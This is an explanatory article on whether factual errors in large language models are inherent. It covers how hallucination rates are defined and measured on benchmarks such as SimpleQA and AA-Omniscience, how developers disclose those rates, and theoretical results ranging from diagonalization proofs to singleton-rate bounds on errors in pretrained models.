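# Residual factual errors in language models: whether they are inherent and how developers disclose them

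## What counts as a factual error, and how errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat assistants that run on such models. They answer factual questions far more reliably than they did a few years ago, but they still state falsehoods, often in the same fluent, assured tone as their correct answers. People disagree about whether engineers can eliminate these errors or only make them rarer, and about how candidly developers report them. Part of the disagreement comes from how errors are counted. OpenAI, for example, published "hallucination rates" ranging from under 1% to 40% for a single 2025 model, and these figures are consistent with one another.

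### Errors and hallucinations

A factual error is a statement in a model's answer that is false about the world. The more popular term, "hallucination", is used more loosely. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post that accompanied a research paper, defines it as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Horokh and Rizzo's *Lecture 9* (2026) records a wider definition that the paper's first author, Adam Kalai, gave in a lecture at MIT: any false information that a model outputs. For the headline measure in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI counted every factual claim containing a minor or major error, regardless of tone. Of these three, only the definition in *Why language models hallucinate* excludes a wrong answer that the model honestly says it is unsure about.

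A model can also contradict a document it was given, but only false claims about the world are factual errors. If a user asks for a summary of a news article that gives the wrong year for a treaty, a summary that repeats the year makes a factual error even though it matches the article. Correcting the year would make the summary true but unfaithful to the article. Researchers call a contradiction of the user's input an intrinsic hallucination, and a contradiction of the training data or of outside reality an extrinsic one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the intrinsic kind with a model that counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK. Anthropic similarly measures "factual" and "input" hallucinations separately, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model.

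### Training, abstention and calibration

Developers make a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, without labels marking which sentences are true or false. The result is a base model. During post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by rewarding the answers they prefer and training it to follow instructions and, with varying success, to admit when it doesn't know something.

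An abstention is an answer that declines to commit, such as "I don't know". Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as a mistake does. The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, so abstentions do not add to it. Many tests are closed-book, meaning that the model must answer from memory, without web search or supplied documents. ChatGPT searches the web by default, so a closed-book score describes the underlying model more than the whole product.

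Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked models to state a percentage confidence with each answer. They also asked the same question 100 times to see whether the answers a model repeated most were more likely to be correct. Confidence and correctness rose together, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

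Developers publish these measurements in several kinds of document. A system card, which Google calls a model card, accompanies a new model and reports its tests, risks and limits. A technical report is more like a research paper and describes how the developer built the model and how it performs, though the two types overlap. Developers can revise either after publication. OpenAI, for example, amended the card for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 to correct health-test figures that came from a misconfigured evaluation. A launch claim is a public statement about accuracy in the developer's announcement or marketing. In a typical example, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) that responses with errors were 30% less common than with the previous model. Because this figure is relative, readers also need the error rate itself to know how many errors remain.

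### Three meanings of "inherent"

People who call factual errors inherent to language models may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that every model must err on some question. This would be true even if each model gave only one wrong answer, to one contrived question, so a user can't infer from it how often errors occur. Mathematical results about what any computer program can and cannot learn bear on this claim.

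A more specific claim is that base models, which are trained only to predict text, must make errors at some rate that depends partly on features of their training data. OpenAI gives the example of predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot learn to predict them, however good it is at finding patterns. Kalai and his co-authors defend a version of the claim and hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

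The claim that matters most to the public is that a finished product must still make some errors, even if it can abstain or search. Kalai and colleagues reject this claim with the counterexample of a program that uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never errs, but it is nearly useless as a general assistant. The example therefore shows that errors are not logically inevitable, but not how much error must remain in a product that attempts most of what people ask. Measurements of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini bear on that question because they can show error rates falling, but they cannot show whether those rates will reach zero.

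A limit on accuracy does not by itself make errors unavoidable. OpenAI concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered, but a model that abstains on those questions has not said anything false.

### Two benchmarks and several rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues introduced, has 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Human annotators wrote each question to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second annotator then answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only those on which the two agreed. To make the questions hard, OpenAI showed annotators four responses from its own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, as they wrote each question, and let them keep it only if at least one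 response was wrong.

A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A false claim makes an answer incorrect even if it is hedged, as when a reply names the right footballer but adds that another one may have scored too. Besides accuracy, Wei and colleagues report the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. They also describe a penalty score, which gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus *p* points for an error. With *p* set to 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, and none of the models they tested in 2024 did.

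The test itself contains errors. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% were faulty, for instance because reputable sources gave different dates. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, later cut the set to 1,000 questions, citing wrong labels, duplicates and an unbalanced choice of topics. These faults hardly matter for a weak model, but if a model misses only a few percent of the questions, much of its measured error could come from the answer key.

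OpenAI's comparison of two small models shows how much the choice of measure matters. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, makes that difference count. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system drafts the questions from authoritative publications, then revises or discards those that are ambiguous or too easy. The test is closed-book, and its instructions tell the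 model to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number in each group, the two main scores are:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The Index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and runs from −100 to 100. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, which also include partial answers and abstentions. Readers easily mistake it for the share of answers that are false. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination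 rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions (81% of the remaining 61%).

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version for that reason alone. The company now calls the Index the Net Score, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 67, compared with 4.8 for the best model in November 2025.

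Applying all these formulas to OpenAI's SimpleQA figures gives the following. The last three rows are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right, of all questions) | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate (wrong, of all questions) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstentions (of all questions) | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
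| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

Someone could fairly describe gpt-5-thinking-mini as wrong 26%, 33% or 54% of the time, and the wording of the test also affects its error rate. When Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on the version of this model that OpenAI offers to developers, it answered 20.8% of questions wrongly. When they added an instruction that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, errors rose to 76.7%, while accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. The model had the same knowledge in both runs, so a large part of its error rate depended on how readily it guessed.

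### From claims to whole answers

Both benchmarks test one short fact at a time, but a reply about a tax rule or an illness may contain dozens of claims. Performance on short questions does not reliably carry over to longer replies. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, both singly and as parts of longer queries, and found systematic disagreement between a model's two sets of answers.

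Developers use two error rates for long answers. The claim-level rate is the share of individual factual claims that are wrong, and the response-level rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one error of a stated severity. If a share *q* of claims is wrong and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Long answers can therefore often contain an error even when the claim-level rate is low. If *q* is 0.8%, the probability of at least one error is about 7.7% for an answer with 10 claims, 33% for 50 claims, and 50% for 86 claims.

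Errors are not independent. Ul Islam and his co-authors found that right and wrong answers come in runs within a long response, each making another of the same kind more likely. This clustering concentrates a given number of errors in fewer answers. If every answer had 10 claims and 0.8% of claims were wrong, the share of answers with an error could range from 0.8%, if every claim in the affected answers were wrong, to 8%, if no answer had more than one error. Independent errors would give a share near the top of that range.

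Error rates also depend on whether minor errors are counted. Aigazine, a news site, gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking as 0.8% of claims wrong and 5.8% of responses with at least one major error. The claim-level rate includes minor errors and the response-level rate does not, so the two figures don't confirm the arithmetic, though they appear to fit it. In an earlier OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and averaged 7.2 correct claims per response. Independent errors at that rate would affect about 29% of responses. OpenAI reported 4.8%, counting only responses with a major error.

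Deciding that a claim is wrong also takes judgment. OpenAI used a language model with web access to grade these conversations, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the humans had missed. Even if that is right, disagreement on one claim in four is large compared with an error rate below 5%. A comparison between two models under the same grader is probably more reliable than either model's absolute error rate.

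### Which questions go into the test

The choice of prompts can affect the error rate more than the choice of formula. With search on, gpt-5-thinking had a claim-level error rate of 4.5% on prompts that imitate production traffic, meaning real conversations between users and a deployed product. Such prompts include whatever people happen to ask, easy or hard. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart in the same OpenAI system card, shows a rate of 0.7% to 1.0% for the same model on public sets of prompts that ask for biographies of notable people or detailed accounts of a topic. Without search, the model answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. Notable people are easy to look up, whereas annotators picked the SimpleQA questions because models had failed on them.

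The measured error rate also depends on settings such as search and how much reasoning a model may do. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.2 Thinking reports that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers had no errors with search and 88.0% had none without it, so the share with an error roughly doubles without search, from 6.1% to 12.0%. Fortune (2026) wrote in its coverage of GPT-6 Astra that several different numbers can count as accurate, depending on the test conditions.

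A user-flagged set consists of conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It can show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but it is a poor measure of how often a model errs in everyday use, because it leaves out the conversations that nobody complained about. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of public claims, records two figures that OpenAI gave for its GPT-5.5 Instant model. Compared with its predecessor, the model made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, but only 37.3% fewer on user-flagged conversations. Selecting conversations in which the old model failed can also make the new model's improvement look larger than it is. Some of the flagged errors occurred by chance, and the old model would avoid a few of them on a second attempt, so a fair comparison has to run both models afresh on the same conversations.

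## The proof that every model must err on some questions, and its limits

No test can show that a language model never errs, because a test has a limited number of questions and people can ask endlessly many. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) instead uses computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. It concludes that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training data or prompts. The proof is sound within its own definitions, but those definitions are broad, and the proof does not show how often errors occur.

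### The formal world

Defining truth precisely for ordinary language is still an open problem, so Xu and colleagues work in a simplified "formal world". Questions and answers are finite strings of characters. A model is a program that returns an answer to every question after a finite number of steps. The ground truth is a function *f* that gives each question *s* a single correct answer, *f*(*s*). In their theorems *f* is computable, meaning that some program could return the correct answer to every question.

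In training, the model receives questions with their correct answers. Each new example can change how the model responds, so one model has many states: untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if every state gives an answer other than *f*(*s*) to at least one question. Under this definition, even a true answer worded differently from *f*(*s*) is a hallucination. In other respects the setting favors the models, which can take as long as they need and learn from any finite number of error-free examples. Xu and colleagues reason that if even these models must err, real ones must too.

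### The diagonal construction

The proof uses diagonalization, the method by which the mathematician Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that some infinite sets are larger than others. It has four steps:

1. List the models. Take any collection of models that a program could list one by one, and give each training state its own place: model 1, model 2, and so on. One such collection, which according to Xu and colleagues includes all existing language models, contains every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.
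2. List the questions, for example from shortest to longest, and alphabetically within each length.
3. Record the answer that each model gives to each question.
4. Choose the truth. For question *i*, pick an answer that differs from those of models 1 to *i*. One always exists, because there are at most *i* answers to avoid and infinitely many strings to choose from.

The table shows how such a construction might begin, using invented answers. The correct answer to question *i* is the smallest positive whole number that none of models 1 to *i* gave; those models' answers are in bold.

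| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **1** | **2** | **1** | **3** |
| Model 2 | 2 | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Model 3 | 1 | 3 | **2** | **2** |
| Model 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | **5** |
| Truth | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Model 3 happens to get question 2 right, but it is wrong on question 3 and every question after that, because the correct answers to those questions are chosen to differ from its own. In general, model *k* is wrong on question *k* and on all of the infinitely many questions after it. More training does not help, because the retrained model is already in the list.

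The argument also covers any single computable model, since its training states form a list, but the truth that makes a model err may differ from model to model. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved a stronger version in which a single truth makes every possible model err infinitely often. No program can compute that truth, because such a program would itself be a model that makes no errors.

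### A truth built to defeat the models

Xu and colleagues fix the list of models first and then choose the correct answers, so they show that for every model there is some possible world in which it errs. They do not show that the actual world is one of these. Since the chosen answers are computable, some program outside the list answers every question correctly.

Bowen Xu's *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) gives a deliberately absurd example. A tester asks a model for the sum of 1 and 1, rejects 2 because the correct answer is now 3, retrains the model, then rejects 3 because the correct answer is now 4. Every learner fails this test, but few people would call the result hallucination.

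Xu and colleagues extend their result to the real world by arguing that the formal world is part of it. That step needs more support, because the real world would have to contain the particular truth that defeats a given model. They also list natural problems, whose answers were not constructed to defeat a model. One is to write out every string of *n* letters that uses only a and b. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than 2ⁿ must fail once *n* is large enough. In their experiment, two versions of GPT-4 listed all the strings of six letters but not all 128 strings of seven. The prompt told the models not to respond with a script, although a few lines of code would have produced the list. Such failures come from limits on computation and do little to explain why a model misstates who won an award.

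The diagonal proof therefore supports only the weakest meaning of "inherent", that every model must err on some question, and only if the truth may be any computable function. It does not apply to the finished products that most people use. Xu and colleagues exempt models that draw on search engines, databases or other outside knowledge, because these sources supply information about the truth beyond the training examples. They call such aids potentially effective, but consider it an open problem whether they can work at scale.

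### Declining to answer

The definition in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, taken literally, makes "I don't know" an error whenever *f* has a different answer. In its discussion, however, the paper accepts that a model that never answers never hallucinates. It adds that a model may refuse any number of questions, but once it answers one that was not in its training data, someone can construct an *f* that makes the answer wrong. Bowen Xu objects to counting "I don't know" as a wrong answer at all, and notes that a model could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by saying it.

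A model that always abstains never makes a false statement, but it is useless. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) makes the same point with a model whose only output is "I am a language model". It is harder to determine how much a model can answer without ever being wrong.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no questions about whether statements in a formal theory of arithmetic are provable or refutable, a program that always finishes and never errs must abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation. Other statements in the theory have neither. If a program always finished and said yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, its yes answers would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, however it handled the rest. Logicians have known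 since the 1950s that no program can do this.

This result is in one way stronger than the diagonal proof about language models, because it allows abstention and does not depend on a truth tailored to particular models. However, it only limits how many questions an error-free program can answer, and does not force the program to give a false answer. It therefore supports the claim that no product can be both error-free and complete in such a domain, but not the claim that a finished product must err.

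Even that limit does not apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, because an algorithm can settle every question in it. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list this theory among the problems prone to hallucination, because the time needed to settle a statement grows doubly exponentially with the statement's length. A wrong answer would come from a lack of time, and the model could still abstain.

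### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal proof and concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That does not follow, because infinitely many errors can still be a tiny fraction of all answers. For example, there are infinitely many multiples of a billion, but they make up only one in every billion whole numbers.

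Users care about how likely the model is to get their questions wrong. Suppose that they ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and question *i* with probability 1/2ⁱ. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but it gets a user's question wrong with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They allowed a question to have several acceptable answers, and defined the hallucination probability as the chance that a model's answer to a randomly drawn question is unacceptable. They proved that, given enough good data, one training method can push this probability below any chosen threshold with as much confidence as desired. The theorem holds for every possible assignment of acceptable answers to questions, including the one that makes every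 model err infinitely often.

The method, which they call Rote Memorizer, stores the questions and answers in its training data and returns a blank for everything else. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a length such that longer questions are very rare. Even if the model fails on all of them, they add little to the hallucination probability.
2. The number of possible questions up to that length is finite, though it may be enormous.
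3. A question that has probability *p* is missing from *m* independent training examples with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, which shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance that the question is missing from 10,000 examples is about 0.005%.
4. With enough examples, the model has probably stored every question except some that are so rare that their combined probability is also small.

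A blank counts as a hallucination here unless it is an acceptable answer. If we treat it as an abstention, Rote Memorizer makes no factual errors, however little data it has, and more data only lets it answer more questions.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions about data. The training questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. Their answers must also be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues say it is essentially enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable. The amount of data in the proof also grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters, far more than any training set could hold.

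Most of those strings are gibberish, but they cannot be excluded because the theorem assumes nothing about grammar or meaning. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that every method needs vast amounts of data under such loose assumptions. For any method with too little data, the average hallucination probability is at least one half for some truth and some distribution of questions. They do not conclude that real models need so much data, since real language has regularities that a model can exploit.

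The theorem thus removes one explanation for the errors of real models, but it does not show that engineers can eliminate them. If a model errs often, the cause must be its data or its algorithms, because the diagonal argument is compatible with a negligible error rate. Other theoretical reasons for error remain, including the statistical lower bound for facts that appear rarely in training data. Whether an error rate is negligible also depends on how the model is used. At one error per million questions, a service that answers a billion questions would still give about a thousand wrong answers. Suzuki and colleagues point out that information theory routinely ignores failures whose probability can be made arbitrarily small, but they accept that other fields may not.

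### Questions unlike past ones

Bowen Xu, a researcher at Temple University, challenges the assumption that future questions resemble past ones. He agrees that data and careful training can make hallucinations rare in what he calls a closed world, where the training data represent the situations a model will encounter. But he argues that a generally intelligent system has to work in an open world, where nobody has specified the tasks in advance and the future may not follow the patterns of the past. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in which a turkey that is fed at the same time every day expects this to continue, but is then slaughtered.

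He distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In false memorization, a model contradicts a fact in its training data, and developers can in principle correct the error because there are only finitely many such facts. In false generalization, a model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets the case wrong. He considers false generalization inevitable, because no finite experience guarantees that a generalization will hold. Having a second model check the first one's answers would not solve the problem, since it would also have to generalize to new cases.

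He also rejects abstention as a way to avoid error. If someone tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, we expect it to work out 1 × 2, not to reply that it doesn't know. This is a good objection to a system that abstains on everything it has not memorized, but it is weaker against one that makes secure inferences like this one and abstains on doubtful ones.

Unlike the diagonal proof, this argument bears directly on the claim that even finished products must err. However, it is a philosophical argument, not a theorem, and it yields no error rate. The possibility that a generalization is wrong means only that nobody can guarantee an error-free record. Errors become very likely if a system states enough uncertain generalizations as fact, so the likelihood of error depends heavily on how well the system can tell which ones are uncertain.

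His definition also leaves out a common kind of factual error. If the world changes and a model repeats an old fact, he calls the result outdated knowledge, not hallucination. A web search can often prevent such errors.

### Error and breadth

Another body of theory studies learners that generate text rather than answer questions. The learner receives examples of valid text and must produce new valid text, much as in pretraining. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, model this as a game. A "language" is an infinite set of strings, which we can think of as the true statements. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list of candidates known to the learner and reveals its strings one at a time. After each, the learner must output a string that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner succeeds if, after some finite number of rounds, everything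 it outputs belongs to the language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one learner succeeds for every countable collection of candidate languages, meaning the languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. The learner eventually stops making errors, although it may never identify the language the adversary chose.

It does this by choosing outputs that would be valid in several candidate languages. Suppose that the examples so far are 8, 16 and 40, and that the candidates are the whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 8. The output 80 is valid in all three languages, while 7 is valid in only one. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the general algorithm. In each round, it forms a sequence of candidates that contain all the examples so far, each a subset of the one before, and outputs a string from a late member of the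 sequence. The true language eventually joins the sequence, and every later candidate is a subset of it, so the outputs are valid. However, they may come from a very small part of the language.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They require a model's possible outputs to converge on all the unseen strings of the language and nothing else. For most collections of candidate languages, no model in a large class that includes next-word predictors can meet that requirement, so such a model must hallucinate if it covers the whole language. This supports the claim that base models must err, provided they must be able to produce every valid statement. A learner that also receives examples of invalid strings can cover the whole language without hallucinating, for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore suggest that feedback in post-training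 may be crucial for reducing hallucination.

The conflict between validity and breadth is milder if we don't require full coverage. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei measured breadth by density, the long-run fraction of strings in an ordered list of the language that the learner produces. According to their later *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), a learner can reach a density of one half for every countable collection while making only finitely many errors. One half is the best possible guarantee, because the learner may not repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up the other half. But a learner can reach this density and still produce very little from long stretches of the list, and the conflict returns when Kleinberg and Wei measure breadth locally.

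Allowing occasional errors can also increase breadth. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, let a learner keep making errors forever as long as their share of its outputs tends to zero. For example, a learner that errs only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes about 20 errors in its first million outputs. Allowing such errors helps most when the adversary permanently withholds most of the language. In the extreme case, the guaranteed coverage approaches 100% with them and zero without them.

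### Collections that require a given error rate

For some collections, a learner cannot stop making errors even if it limits itself to a narrow range of outputs. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) rank collections by the long-run share of rounds in which a learner must err. This rate differs from the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience because the learner cannot abstain in any round.

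Their first example is a tree that splits in two at every level. Each branching point on level *d* holds *d* strings, and a language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the top. Once the adversary reveals one string at a branching point, the learner knows that the others there are valid too. When the adversary has used them all, the learner has to guess which way the path goes, and the adversary can always make that guess wrong. The learner therefore errs at least once per level. But the branching points hold more strings at each level, so the learner can keep making errors forever while its long-run error rate is zero. It need make only 100 errors in the first 5,050 rounds (2%) and 1,000 in the first 500,500 (0.2%).

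Panigrahi and colleagues vary the number of strings and branches in the tree to build, for every error rate above zero and up to 100%, a collection that a learner can generate at that rate but no lower. The rate is 100% for the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers, because the learner never produces a valid new string if the adversary always picks a number larger than any that either side has mentioned. They also show that the required error rate and the achievable breadth can vary separately. For any positive error rate and any density up to one half, some collection requires at least that error rate and allows at most that density.

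All these examples are uncountable collections, which are too large for their members to be numbered. For countable collections, the original theorem still holds and finitely many errors are enough. If the set of true statements must have a finite description, such as a program that generates it, then the candidates are countable and the ranking does not apply. But Suzuki and colleagues caution that the truth is not guaranteed to be computable. The ranking therefore only conditionally supports the claim that base models must err at a rate that depends on what they are learning. It does not predict any real model's error rate, because it assumes that an adversary chooses the worst possible order of examples and that the learner can never abstain.

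### Producing something new

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model's innovation rate as its chance of producing a statement that was not in its training data. In their framework, every statement in the training data is true, so a model can hallucinate only by producing a new statement. They also prove that new statements are almost always hallucinations, assuming that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

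In the proof, *K* is the largest possible number of true statements and *U* is the number of statements not in the training data. Since all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true and at most *K* of them are, each is true with probability at most *K*/*U*. So on average, at least a fraction 1 − *K*/*U* of the model's new output is false. If there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, that fraction is at least 99.9999%. Within the framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only if it never says anything new.

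In a small experiment, Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the few before it. They then had people and AI models judge whether the generated text could be a review. The share of text that failed this test closely tracked the share that was new. But the judges did not assess whether the text was true, so the experiment offers little evidence about factual errors.

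The theorem supports the claim about base models, again only under certain conditions. It covers text generated without varying prompts and without feedback on whether statements are true. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps producing new statements. The most restrictive condition is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, but it fails for a sum such as 14159 + 26535, because a model that has learned to add can give the right answer without having seen it.

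## The statistical argument: why pretraining produces errors on rare facts

Unlike the diagonal argument, research on facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, puts a number on the errors of base models. This line of research began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), continued in OpenAI's preprint of September 2025, and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its best-known result is that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. The main condition is that the model is calibrated, meaning here that its output matches the statistics of its training text.

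### Predicting and inventing

Kalai and Vempala use an example to show why a model that predicts text well can be a poor source of facts. In the example, a post reports that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People write many posts like this, so the model should give them a fairly high probability. But if the model composes a new one, that post will almost certainly be false, because there are far more possible lunches than lunches that people actually ate.

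To turn this into a theorem, they assume ideal conditions. Each training document contains at most one fact and no falsehoods, and all documents are independent draws from a source that never changes. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on *n* documents then satisfies

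hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by *n*. The last two terms are tiny if false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training set is large. If half of all lunch posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate in general.

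Das and Srivastava point out that this framework has no separate definition of truth. It treats any statement that the source of the training documents can produce as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated something true that Wikipedia omits. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition for simplicity and say that adding a separate definition of truth would not change their results. A more serious limitation is that the language model in their framework receives no questions and cannot say "I don't know". The later papers remove this limitation with a more general argument.

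### From generating to classifying

That argument starts from a yes-or-no question: is this statement valid? Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the source of the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We count its answer as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors, and as "error" otherwise. Theorem 1 of the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues relates the model's score on this test to the errors it makes when it generates text:

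err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the generative error rate, the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate, the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
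- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. δ is the difference between how often the model generates one of them and how often the source of the training data does.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the birthdays of ten people appear equally often in the source, and that the model has learned eight of them. There are 10 true statements and 3,640 false ones. The model generates each learned birthday 10% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it pairs one of the other two people with a random date. Each of these pairings has a probability of 0.0274%, just under the threshold of 0.0275%, so the model classifies them all as errors on the test. It therefore misclassifies two of the ten true statements and none of the false ones. True statements make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The eight learned birthdays make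 up 80% of the statements from both the model and the source, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half makeup of the test, and the proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately:

1. Some errors have a probability above the threshold, so the model wrongly accepts them. Each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is over twice as much.
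2. Some valid statements fall at or below the threshold, so the model wrongly rejects them. They appear in the test half as often as in the source, so doubling the misclassification rate recovers their frequency in the source. If δ is small, the model generates low-probability statements about as often as the source does. But few of the ones it generates can be valid, because there are at most |*V*| valid statements in this group and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest are errors.

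Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model generated high-probability statements too often or too rarely, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor would improve its predictions, so training would not have reached an optimum. A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it. It also differs from a weather forecaster's calibration because δ compares the model's output with its training text.

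The bound depends on this condition. If the model in the example never mentioned the two unfamiliar people, it would make no errors. It would then state the eight known birthdays 100% of the time instead of 80%, so δ would be 20% and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors.

### Facts that appear only once

To apply the theorem to real questions, we need to know how many have no answer in the training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples, including repetitions. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and another 8 people's appear ten times each, the singleton rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, even though 20 of the 28 birthdays appear only once.

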